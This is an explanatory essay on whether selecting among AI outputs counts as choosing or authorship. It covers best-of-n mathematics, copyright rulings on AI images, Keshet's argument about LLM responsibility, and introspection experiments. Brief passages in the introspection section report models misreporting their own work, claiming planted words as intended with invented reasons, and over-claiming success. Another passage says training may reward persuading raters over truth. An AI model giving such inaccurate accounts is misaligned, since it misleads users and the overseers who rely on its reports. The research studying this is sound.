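The generator limits what selection can achieve. If the model succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts, keeping the best of 16 would raise its success rate to 1.6 per cent. A poor scorer also limits selection. Suppose the scorer accepts every correct solution but also a tenth of the wrong ones, and the system keeps one of the accepted solutions at random. In the original example, only 53 per cent of accepted solutions would be correct. The success rate with 16 attempts would be 51 per cent, and no number of attempts would raise it above 53 per cent.

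### How far selection moves the output

Researchers measure how much best-of-n changes a model's behaviour with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an output *y* has probability *p(y)* in a single draw and *q(y)* after selection, the divergence is

D = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)]

It is zero if selection changes nothing, and it grows as selection favours outputs that the model would rarely have produced in one attempt. For a scorer that never gives two outputs the same score, the result is

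D = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, we can describe each output by its rank *u*, the share of the model's possible outputs that the scorer would place below it. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of *n* draws ranks below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) under this density. The average of ln *u* is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For 16 candidates, this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats.

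A scorer that only passes or fails each candidate produces many ties, so it moves the output less. In the programming example, selection raises the probability of a correct solution from 0.1 to 0.815 and lowers that of a wrong one from 0.9 to 0.185. The exact divergence is

0.815 ln(0.815/0.1) + 0.185 ln(0.185/0.9) = 1.42 nats

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that, when a model has a limited number of distinct outputs, the divergence never exceeds the value for a scorer without ties. The gap can be very large. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) considers a model with only two equally likely outputs. The value without ties keeps growing as *n* increases, but the true divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most make the better output certain.

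The divergence measures how strongly an output points to selection. Suppose we see one output and don't know whether it was a single draw or the best of 16. If it was the best of 16, it will on average favour that explanation by 1.84 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 6 to 1.

The divergence does not show whether anybody had a reason for the selection. Because the derivation uses only ranks, the divergence is 1.84 nats whether the scorer ranks answers by honesty, by flattery or by a meaningless code computed from their letters. The meaningless code is as consistent and as arbitrary as the shopper's left-hand rule. If the scorer instead ranked the candidates in a new random order each time, the divergence would be zero.

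We also can't tell who did the selecting from how far the outputs diverge from the original model's. Engineers can train a model to produce in one attempt roughly what it used to produce when the best of 16 candidates was selected. The divergence would be about the same, but nothing would be comparing 16 candidates any more.

To find out what each party contributes, we have to change one and leave the other alone. If a different scorer would have kept a different candidate from the same 16, the first scorer made the difference among those 16, but not necessarily between the winner and an answer the generator never produced. Suppose an assistant reduces 200 job applicants to a shortlist of three, and a manager hires one. The manager chose her over the other two, but not over the 197 whose applications never reached him. As with the shopper's soup, we have to specify the alternatives before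 asking who chose.

### When winners shape the next candidates

The division of labour is less clear when the scores affect what the generator produces next. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs in this way. A user supplies a starting program and a procedure for scoring new versions. The language models propose changes, and the system runs and scores the results. It stores promising programs in a database and includes some of them when it prompts the models for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice.

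Repeated selection can reach results that a single round would almost never produce. Suppose a better program needs five changes, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of finding each one in any attempt. It would make all five at once in only 1 in 10 billion attempts. But if each change improves the score and the system keeps it before looking for the next, finding all five takes about 500 attempts on average.

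In such a system, the scorer helps determine which candidates exist as well as which one wins. The people who wrote the scoring procedure therefore have more influence than someone who inspects a single batch, although they may never see most of the candidates. They chose the standard for a good program rather than comparing the candidates and picking the winner themselves.

### One picture from thousands

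Copyright officials have had to decide what a person contributes by picking from a machine's output. They must determine whether a human is the author of the work, which is different from whether somebody chose it. American copyright protects an author's expression but not the idea behind it, so a person who suggests a painting of an elephant at sunset has no copyright in the painting someone else makes.

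The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that prompts alone don't give users of current systems enough control to be authors. The Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. It included these things, but the system determined the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and gave it a human hand to hold the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different picture.

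According to the Copyright Office, repeating or revising a prompt makes no difference to copyright, which depends on originality rather than effort. Each new attempt "re-rolls" the dice, giving the user more outputs to select from but no more control over how the system makes them.

Some commenters thought that users could become authors by accepting an output that matched what they had in mind. One compared such a user to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until it looks right. The Authors Guild compared the user to someone who keeps spinning a roulette wheel until they like the result. Law professor Daniel Gervais observed that someone who enters a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one has not become its author. The Office sided with the critics and held that selecting a single output isn't in itself a creative act.

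The U.S. Copyright Office can recognise someone as an author even when chance affects the work. Jackson Pollock couldn't predict where every drop of paint would land, but he controlled the colours, the layers and his own movements. A wildlife photographer with a fixed camera sets the angle and exposure, though she can't decide when an animal will walk past. Selecting more than one item can also count as authorship. The Office registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, whose pictures came from the image generator Midjourney. The registration covers the human author's text and the selection and arrangement of text and pictures, but not the pictures themselves.

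ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (2025), a blog post published the same day as the Office's report, welcomed the position on arranging and editing outputs but argued that the Office could not separate these activities from repeated prompting. The objection has some force, because a user who revises a prompt after seeing what it produced may be changing the odds as well as trying again. If her revisions raise the share of pictures with the composition she wants from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, she has gained control over the odds, as the submarine captain had when he decided which turns to assign to the dice. The Office is right that she still doesn't control the details of any one picture.

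#### Allen's 624 prompts

The dispute is now before a federal court in Colorado. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art award at a state fair, and sued after the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it. The Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in January, describes how he made the picture. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney produced four pictures. He then selected one, asked for variations on it, picked one of those, and edited it with other software.

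That makes at least 2,496 pictures before the variations. If they had all come from one prompt and Allen had simply kept his favourite, the formula for best-of-n would give 6.8 nats, compared with 1.84 for 16 candidates. This number would make no difference to the Office, which holds that he was approving pictures Midjourney had made, however many he rejected. It compares him to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and turns down several attempts.

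Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen has compared his use of AI to using a camera. He also argues that artists have long been able to adopt accidents as their own, citing a 1951 case about engravings of old paintings. The court in that case suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could claim the resulting variation. The Copyright Office answers that the slip would at least have been the engraver's own, whereas Allen wants to adopt something made by another party. Allen concedes that selecting a shell at the beach may not make a person its owner.

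Allen's selection shaped his later options at one step, as in AlphaEvolve. By the Office's own description, the variations resembled the picture he had selected in style and composition. This weakens the Office's argument that he could only accept or reject a whole picture at each stage, and that nothing suggests his earlier prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one. One round of variations gave him only a little control, which may not have been enough for authorship, but he had more than a visitor to a gallery has.

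The Office says it could probably have registered the work if Allen had disclaimed the part Midjourney generated, but he refused. Myers (2026), in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*, describes the case as pending and says both sides have asked the judge to decide it without a trial.

#### Other courts and other lines

Chinese courts agree that an author must be human but have reached different results. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in 2023 that a man was the author of a picture he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court reasoned that his selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments reflected his personal expression. In a decision reported in 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang refused protection for Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because it did not find enough original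 human contribution in them.

Japanese guidelines go further towards recognising the person who selects. They list the user's choice among multiple outputs as one factor in deciding whether a work qualifies for copyright, along with how detailed the prompts are, the number of attempts and any later human changes.

These decisions are about authorship, so they can't settle who chose. American officials deny that Allen became the author of his picture by choosing it, but they never dispute that he chose it. Their brief says that he selected his favourite.

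### The photographer and the driftwood

Shaping the options is different from having a reason to select one of them. A photographer and a driftwood collector may each end up with one object out of many, but the photographer shaped her options while the collector found his. Either may have a reason to keep a particular object, or none.

| | Has a reason to prefer this one | Has no reason to prefer this one |
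|---|---|---|
| Shaped the options | A photographer poses a sitter, takes 50 pictures and keeps the one with the liveliest expression | The photographer keeps one of several pictures that look the same |
| Found the options | A walker takes home a piece of driftwood because it looks like a heron | The walker takes whichever piece is nearest |

Choosing depends on having reasons for the selection. The photographer who wants a lively expression and the walker who wants a heron are both choosing, while the other two, who have no such reasons, are only picking. Authorship depends on control over the options. The photographer is therefore the author of the picture she keeps, even if she can't tell it apart from the other pictures she was left with, but the walker is never the author of the wood, however well he selects.

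The treatment of the comic book fits this pattern. If the walker arranges a dozen pieces of driftwood into a flock of birds, he can be the author of the flock, because he controlled the arrangement, but he isn't the author of any piece.

Allen had less control than the photographer but more than the walker, who can't influence what the sea washes up. The U.S. Copyright Office gives an example in which the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced 12 pictures. All of them showed a green ceramic pitcher in the shape of an owl, so the prompt's writer evidently controlled that much. The pitcher's exact shape, the shade of green and the colour of the eyes varied. The Office treats what stayed the same as an idea and what varied as expression. In American law, then, control over the options is not enough unless it extends to features that count as expression. A court could agree with the Office about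 how much Allen controlled and still draw the line between idea and expression elsewhere.

Allen's reasons for choosing the picture also apply to only some of its features. Just as Sober's toy selected green balls only for being small, someone may keep an owl pitcher for its elegant handle and get yellow eyes too. She chose the pitcher, but it would be misleading to say that she chose yellow eyes. We could test this by showing her the same pitcher with blue eyes. If she would have kept it just as readily, the colour played no part in her choice. Photographers also get details they didn't ask for, such as a stranger in the background, so Allen differs from them only in degree.

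Newer tools reduce that difference. Midjourney now lets users mark part of a picture and regenerate only that part, and the U.S. Copyright Office accepts that such tools can give a person control over individual elements. If the owner of the pitcher dislikes the yellow eyes, she can replace them and keep the handle. She has then chosen each feature that she changed for a reason or considered and left alone.

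## Must a selector have aims and meanings of its own?

The pitcher's owner replaces the yellow eyes because she dislikes them. A program that scores pictures for colour could make the same replacement, but its score would reflect what its designers wanted. On some views, this difference matters more than any question about chance, because a system can choose, or be responsible for what it does, only if its aims and meanings are its own.

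In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) defends a view of this kind and concludes that language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility, even though people can judge their outputs right or wrong.

### Keshet's argument

Keshet's argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to take one's actions as one's own.
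3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the link between responsibility and commitment by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame the deceiver because the deception expresses a course she has committed herself to. He explains what commitment involves with the example of a promise. A person who intends to keep a promise understands what she has undertaken, can recognise later whether she has succeeded, and can admit that a failure was hers.

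On this account, free will means acting for reasons, regarding one's actions as one's own and controlling them. Keshet says it doesn't depend on indeterminism. The conclusion would follow even without the premise about free will, because being unable to bear commitments is enough to rule a system out.

Keshet's remarks about sampling therefore add little to his argument. On his account, a model would be no more responsible if engineers switched it to greedy decoding or connected its sampler to a quantum source of randomness. He is right that giving different answers to the same prompt isn't evidence of choice. But his case for excluding language models depends on their supposed lack of meanings and commitments of their own, and changing or removing the sampler would not supply these.

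### Meaning for the system itself

Keshet illustrates intrinsic intentionality with a person who sees a dog in a yard and thinks there is a dog there. The thought means something to her, and if there were no dog, she would be mistaken. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people use it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake.

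Keshet draws on two older arguments to class language models with the thermometer. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, which he can't read. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters to the rules and passes back other characters that form sensible answers. Searle does what a computer running a program does, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that following rules for symbols is not enough to understand what they mean.

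Critics replied that Searle is only part of the system, and that no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. The critics can say that his head would then contain a second system whose understanding he doesn't share. That sounds odd, but so does memorising such a rulebook. The example shows that someone can carry out the steps of a program without understanding its subject. It is weaker evidence that nothing made up of such steps could understand.

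The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a different problem in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find that every definition led only to more characters. Harnad thought some basic symbols must be connected to an ability to recognise things through the senses. Other symbols could then get their meaning from these. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes could learn what a zebra is from a description.

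These arguments require different things of a machine. A robot that could tell horses from cows would partly meet Harnad's demand. Searle thought cameras wouldn't help, because they would only send more symbols into the room. Keshet applies Harnad's problem to models trained on text, and cites evidence that models also trained on images and sound still rely too heavily on text. But this reliance is a limitation of particular models, and better training could reduce it.

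Keshet also allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physically realised, so he can't exclude language models just because they are physical mechanisms. He has to explain what a mechanism must be like for its states to mean something to it. His main answer is that language models learn only statistical regularities in text, so the details of their training matter.

### Training on sampled outputs

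According to Keshet, a model learns to predict the next token of human-written text, and sampling begins only when people use the finished model. This is a fair description of pretraining, the first and longest stage, but it leaves out reinforcement learning. In that later stage, the model samples answers, a scorer rates them, and a training program changes the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Wang, Yu and colleagues trained their models on mathematics problems this way.

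In a simple version, the training program changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its scores for tokens, by

Δθ = η (r − r̄) ∇ log p(y)

θ stands for the weights, y is a sampled answer, p(y) is the probability the model gave it, r is its rating and r̄ is the average rating of the answers sampled with it. The gradient ∇ log p(y) is the direction of change in the weights that makes the answer more likely, and η sets the size of the step. The update makes answers rated above average more likely and answers rated below average less likely.

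Suppose a model recommends honesty in 70 per cent of its answers, and a scorer gives 1 to honest recommendations and 0 to the rest. In a typical batch of ten, seven answers get 1 and three get 0, so the average is 0.7. To keep the calculation small, we can let the program adjust only one number, d, the difference between the model's scores for the two recommendations. At the start, d is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Averaged over the ten answers, the rule raises it by

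η [7 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 3 × (−0.7) × (−0.7)] / 10 = 0.21η

With η at 1, the probability of an honest recommendation rises from 0.70 to 0.74. After ten such rounds, it is about 0.91.

Unlike best-of-n, which keeps an answer and leaves the model unchanged, reinforcement learning changes the model and can discard the answers. It depends on sampling because the scorer can reward only what the model produces. As with best-of-n, an answer that the model almost never produces will rarely be available to score.

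Keshet's description of training therefore doesn't fit models that have been through this stage. They produce certain answers partly because earlier answers of that kind succeeded by some standard, not only because people often write such things. Keshet could reply that the standard is still external, a point he already makes about reasoning models that select among candidate answers. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, similarly objects that AI systems get their aims from outside and that any randomness in them reflects their developers' decisions.

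However, an aim can come from outside a system and still belong to it. Alice's standards also come from her genes and upbringing, so if an outside origin disqualified an aim, few human aims would count. Rehak makes a stronger point when he says that calling a product an agent can distract from the organisations that build and deploy it. Reinforcement learning increases their influence, because they decide what the scorer rewards.

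### Where could meanings come from?

Functionalists think that a mental state is defined by what it does. Alice's belief that it is raining is about rain because of its causal role. For example, seeing rain produces the belief, and the belief leads her to take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry. On this view, anything with states that play the same role has the same belief, whether it is made of neurons or silicon.

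Keshet replies that equivalent inputs and outputs don't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalism also concerns what happens between input and output. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. It might talk like Alice, but none of its states would do what her beliefs do, so a functionalist can deny that it has beliefs. The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared a rhyme in advance is relevant because it concerns the causal role of an internal state, but it shows only one such role, and a belief has many.

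Other philosophers look to history. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan argued that a state's content depends on the past effects of similar states that explain why those states were kept. A frog snaps at any small, dark thing that flies past. On this kind of account, the state that triggers the snap is about flies, or food, because catching them helped the frog's ancestors survive. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, it has made an error, whether or not anyone interprets it that way. Such accounts give a system a way to be mistaken, which Keshet's thermometer lacks.

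Reinforcement learning could supply a history of this sort. Suppose training strengthened an internal state because it tracked whether a piece of code would run. The state's function would then be to indicate that the code will run, and it would be wrong whenever it was active and the code crashed. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend an account along these lines in *The Vector Grounding Problem*.

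Fodor's question about the polar bear also applies to training. If human raters reward answers that look true, and those answers usually are true, training might have selected a state for tracking truth or for tracking what persuades raters. As with the bear's fur, we can try to decide between them by asking which one earned the reward. If raters would have rewarded a persuasive falsehood just as highly, the state's function was probably to track what persuades them. Scoring code by running it reduces this problem, though a program can pass a set of tests and still be wrong.

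A more general objection is that history seems to matter too much. If a lightning strike produced an exact copy of Alice, the copy would talk about Alice's friend just as Alice does, but on a strictly historical account none of its thoughts would yet be about anything. Many people find this hard to believe, though Donald Davidson, who introduced a case like this in 1987, accepted it.

Dennett used history to question the distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality. He described a drinks machine built to detect American quarters, which somebody moves to Panama because it also accepts a local coin. The state that used to mean "quarter" now means the local coin, because that is what people use it to detect. Dennett thought that natural selection gives human states their meaning in a similar way, so our intentionality is derived too. If so, Keshet's requirement excludes everyone.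 On Millikan's view, a history of selection can give a state content that doesn't depend on an interpreter, and Keshet would have to explain why training could not.

*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* argues that if natural selection has shaped an animal's goal-directed behaviour, the animal no more causes that behaviour itself than a robot lawnmower does, because selection has in effect fixed in advance what the animal will do. On this model, the animal acts as an agent when its inherited goals leave open what it will do and it has to weigh them in the situation at hand.

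By this standard, a model trained to refuse a certain request isn't acting as an agent when it refuses, but it might be when honesty and kindness conflict in a new case. The account describes the final step as symmetry breaking, but Deneubourg's ants also break symmetry when they settle on one of two equal branches. Agency must therefore depend on how the system weighs its goals, which selection or training can also shape.

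### Reinforcement learners and world models

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2024) that artificial reinforcement learners can meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. They interact with an environment and learn to produce the outputs that lead to reward. He thinks those that also use a model of the environment to compare possible actions can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

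A system might contain information about its environment even if nobody built a separate model into it. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2025, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) restates and extends it. The method is to give an agent goals and infer what it "expects" from its first action.

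Suppose a robot opens a stiff door on 70 per cent of attempts. We tell it to press one of two buttons and then try the door ten times. If it presses A, it succeeds by opening the door at most k times, and if it presses B, by opening it more than k times. B gives the better chance of success when k is 6 (0.65), and A does when k is 7 (0.62). A capable robot will therefore switch from B to A when k rises from 6 to 7, and from this switch we can infer that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time, without trying it ourselves.

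The original theorem applies to a deterministic agent in a finite world that it can fully observe. The agent has to be good at every goal of a given depth, n, which is roughly the number of subgoals it must achieve in order. "Good" means that its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, and P̂ is our estimate from the agent's behaviour, then

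|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The estimate improves as the agent becomes able to achieve longer sequences of subgoals.

Cifuentes proves a similar result for agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half, and also covers worlds that an agent can only partly observe. Randomness weakens the guarantee. With P at 0.7, δ at 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the greatest possible error is 0.048 for a deterministic agent and 0.074 for a random one. But we can still make the error as small as we like if the random agent can achieve deep enough goals, so an agent this capable can't substitute randomness for information about its world.

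The theorem doesn't establish that language models must have world models in this sense, because nobody has shown that they come close to the best possible performance on such a wide range of goals. It is also about what an outsider can reconstruct. A table listing the best action for every goal would contain a world model too, and Keshet could say that the information in it means something only to the person who extracts it. The theorem does rule out a system that is this successful in the world while capturing only relations among symbols.

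### Automata and agents

Accounts that start from living bodies hold that neither information nor reward is enough for agency. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) give three conditions for autonomous agency: an agent must be a product of its own activity, as an organism is when it keeps rebuilding its body; it must generate its own norms or goals; and it must be the origin and sustained source of its interaction with its surroundings. They think language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. They describe ChatGPT as a linguistic automaton, a "library-that-talks", which can perform tasks that have a purpose but has no purposes of its own.

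Barandiaran and Almendros also say that a model's own activity doesn't directly affect it. That is true once the model's weights are fixed, but during reinforcement learning its answers help determine how they change. The model is still very different from an organism, which dies if it stops maintaining itself. Their conditions explain why a bacterium has something at stake and a language model apparently doesn't. They are less convincing as conditions for choosing, since someone whose body depended entirely on machines could still choose between two books for a reason.

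Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, requires less of an agent. She rejects Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's definition of an agent as anything that brings about a change in its environment, because it would include earthquakes. Following Steward, she counts something as an agent if what happens can be up to it. She explains this with the philosopher Edmund Husserl's phrase "indeterminate determinability". For example, people who know Alice well can largely predict what she will do because she has a characteristic style, but she can always depart from it.

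A language model seems to fit this description, since its probabilities give it a style and the sampler lets it depart from the most likely wording. Van Lier sees the resemblance but leaves open whether language models are agents. A loaded die also has a stable pattern from which any throw can depart, so the description can't be sufficient for agency unless the agent itself determines when to depart. Van Lier also asks whether training on text can count as a personal history or whether that requires interaction with others. Reinforcement learning supplies some interaction, because a scorer's responses to the model's own answers shape what it becomes.

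In the meantime, she suggests treating a model and its user as a collaborative agent. The user writes the prompt, judges the result and corrects it, so the pair has aims and understanding even if the model contributes neither.

### Disowning words

Keshet claims that language models have no perspective from which they could endorse or disown an output. Researchers can partly test this with a prefill, which is text they insert as the beginning of a model's reply or as a whole earlier reply. Many systems allow this, and the model then continues as if it had produced the text.

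*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but replaced the answer with a random word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say it, the models typically replied that it was an accident.

A model could give this answer just by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" doesn't fit. To find out whether anything else was involved, Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity for the inserted word and added it to the model's activity while the model processed the original sentence. The model was then more likely to say that it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason why the word had come to mind. He tested this on 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for an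 unrelated word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the right pattern after the inserted word. The answer therefore depended partly on the model's internal state before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

In a related test, Lindsey injected a pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time. The 2025 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and notes that his method puts models in an unnatural situation.

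People can lose track of their choices too. In an experiment Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported in 2005, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps and often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. So a model's readiness to accept a planted word doesn't by itself show that it never owns what it says.

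#### Recognising words and standing by them

Later work tested more natural cases. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as independent versus blockbuster games. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reply. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone had inserted part of its reply, it correctly said so in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of insertion. It never said that text it had produced itself was inserted. With the most helpful prompting, it identified 95 per cent of insertions of one kind.

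Wang and colleagues also recorded how often a model moved away from the inserted preference. Opus 4.5 did so in 49 per cent of cases with one kind of insertion, often without identifying the text as foreign. Across models and conditions, recognising an insertion and resisting it were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08.

This result splits what Keshet calls taking an action as one's own into recognising that one did it and standing by it. A person can recognise that she wrote a cruel letter but no longer stand by it, or sign a letter that somebody else wrote and stand by every word. Models show some sign of both abilities, but neither is reliable. On software tasks, some models were more likely to claim successful work than failures, and Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work, so their answers can't depend only on who produced the work.

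Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs that models recognise their own text without asking them about it. They had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's uncertainty about the next token as it read the answers. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. In Llama-3.1-70B, this effect appeared only in the later stages of training.

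Asvin G. and Lindsey examined saved versions of another model, OLMo-3-32B, to find out which training stage makes a model treat its own text differently. The effect appeared before reinforcement learning, when the model learned to imitate example answers, but only for text in the assistant's turn. It spread to other text when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and became stronger with reinforcement learning.

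The effect may not require any thought like "I wrote this". A model generally finds its own text likely, and Asvin G. and Lindsey found an internal signal of surprise that influences how uncertain the model is about what comes next. Similarly, Alice might read her own old diary entry more easily than a stranger's without realising that she wrote it. When Asvin G. and Lindsey asked models whether a reply contained inserted text, the models could often tell, but through a different mechanism that operated only when the question came up.

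### Selection, choice and responsibility

Keshet's title is about choosing, but he concludes that language models can't be responsible. Van Lier points out that we hold a twelve-year-old responsible for writing on a wall but not a cat for scratching a couch, because we don't expect the cat to understand why this upsets us. Yet a cat that moves from a cold chair to a warm one because it expects to be more comfortable there has plausibly made a choice. Even if Keshet is right about responsibility, it doesn't follow that language models can't choose.

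| | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A process that realises or keeps one of several outcomes | Sober's toy lets only the smallest balls through |
| Choosing | Taking something to count in favour of an option, and selecting the option because of it | The cat moves to the warm chair |
| Moral responsibility | An understanding of moral demands, and the ability to take an action as one's own and answer for it | The child can explain, regret and clean up the writing |

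Selection needs no aims or meanings, but choosing seems to need some, because a system can't treat warmth as a reason to choose a chair unless one of its states is about warmth. If that state were about warmth only for an observer, the reason would belong to the observer's explanation and not to the system. Keshet's requirement of intrinsic intentionality is therefore more plausible for choosing than many of his critics would allow. But choosing doesn't require the system to have invented its aims, and a functionalist or a follower of Millikan can say how a trained system might have meanings of its own.

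Commitment is a further step, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines by behaviour. An agent is committed to a goal if, from some point on, its actions continue to score highly on a measure of intention towards the goal, and the score falls significantly only when the agent believes it has reached the goal or can't reach it. An AI system that keeps trying to repair a program until the tests pass could be committed in this sense. Keshet also requires the system to understand the goal as something it has undertaken. A person who promises to repair the program but gives up after an hour fails the behavioural test, but she still owes somebody an explanation because she undertook the repair.

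Keshet thinks language models fail here because a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. People also contradict themselves, and a model that saw both conversations might produce a reconciliation. That reconciliation would matter only if it then constrained what the model did, even when nobody reminded it. The hangman experiments show that a model can easily lose even an arbitrary secret word when the system discards its private reasoning. A lasting record would help a model keep to an earlier decision, but it wouldn't by itself make the model feel bound by that decision.

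Suppose a model that handles refunds rejects a valid claim because it has misread the delivery date. We can test whether the date was its reason by correcting the date and seeing whether the decision changes. If it does, and if the model's states represent the date in their own right, the rejection may have been the model's choice. Even so, Keshet is right that, for present systems, the customer should look to the company for an apology and her money.
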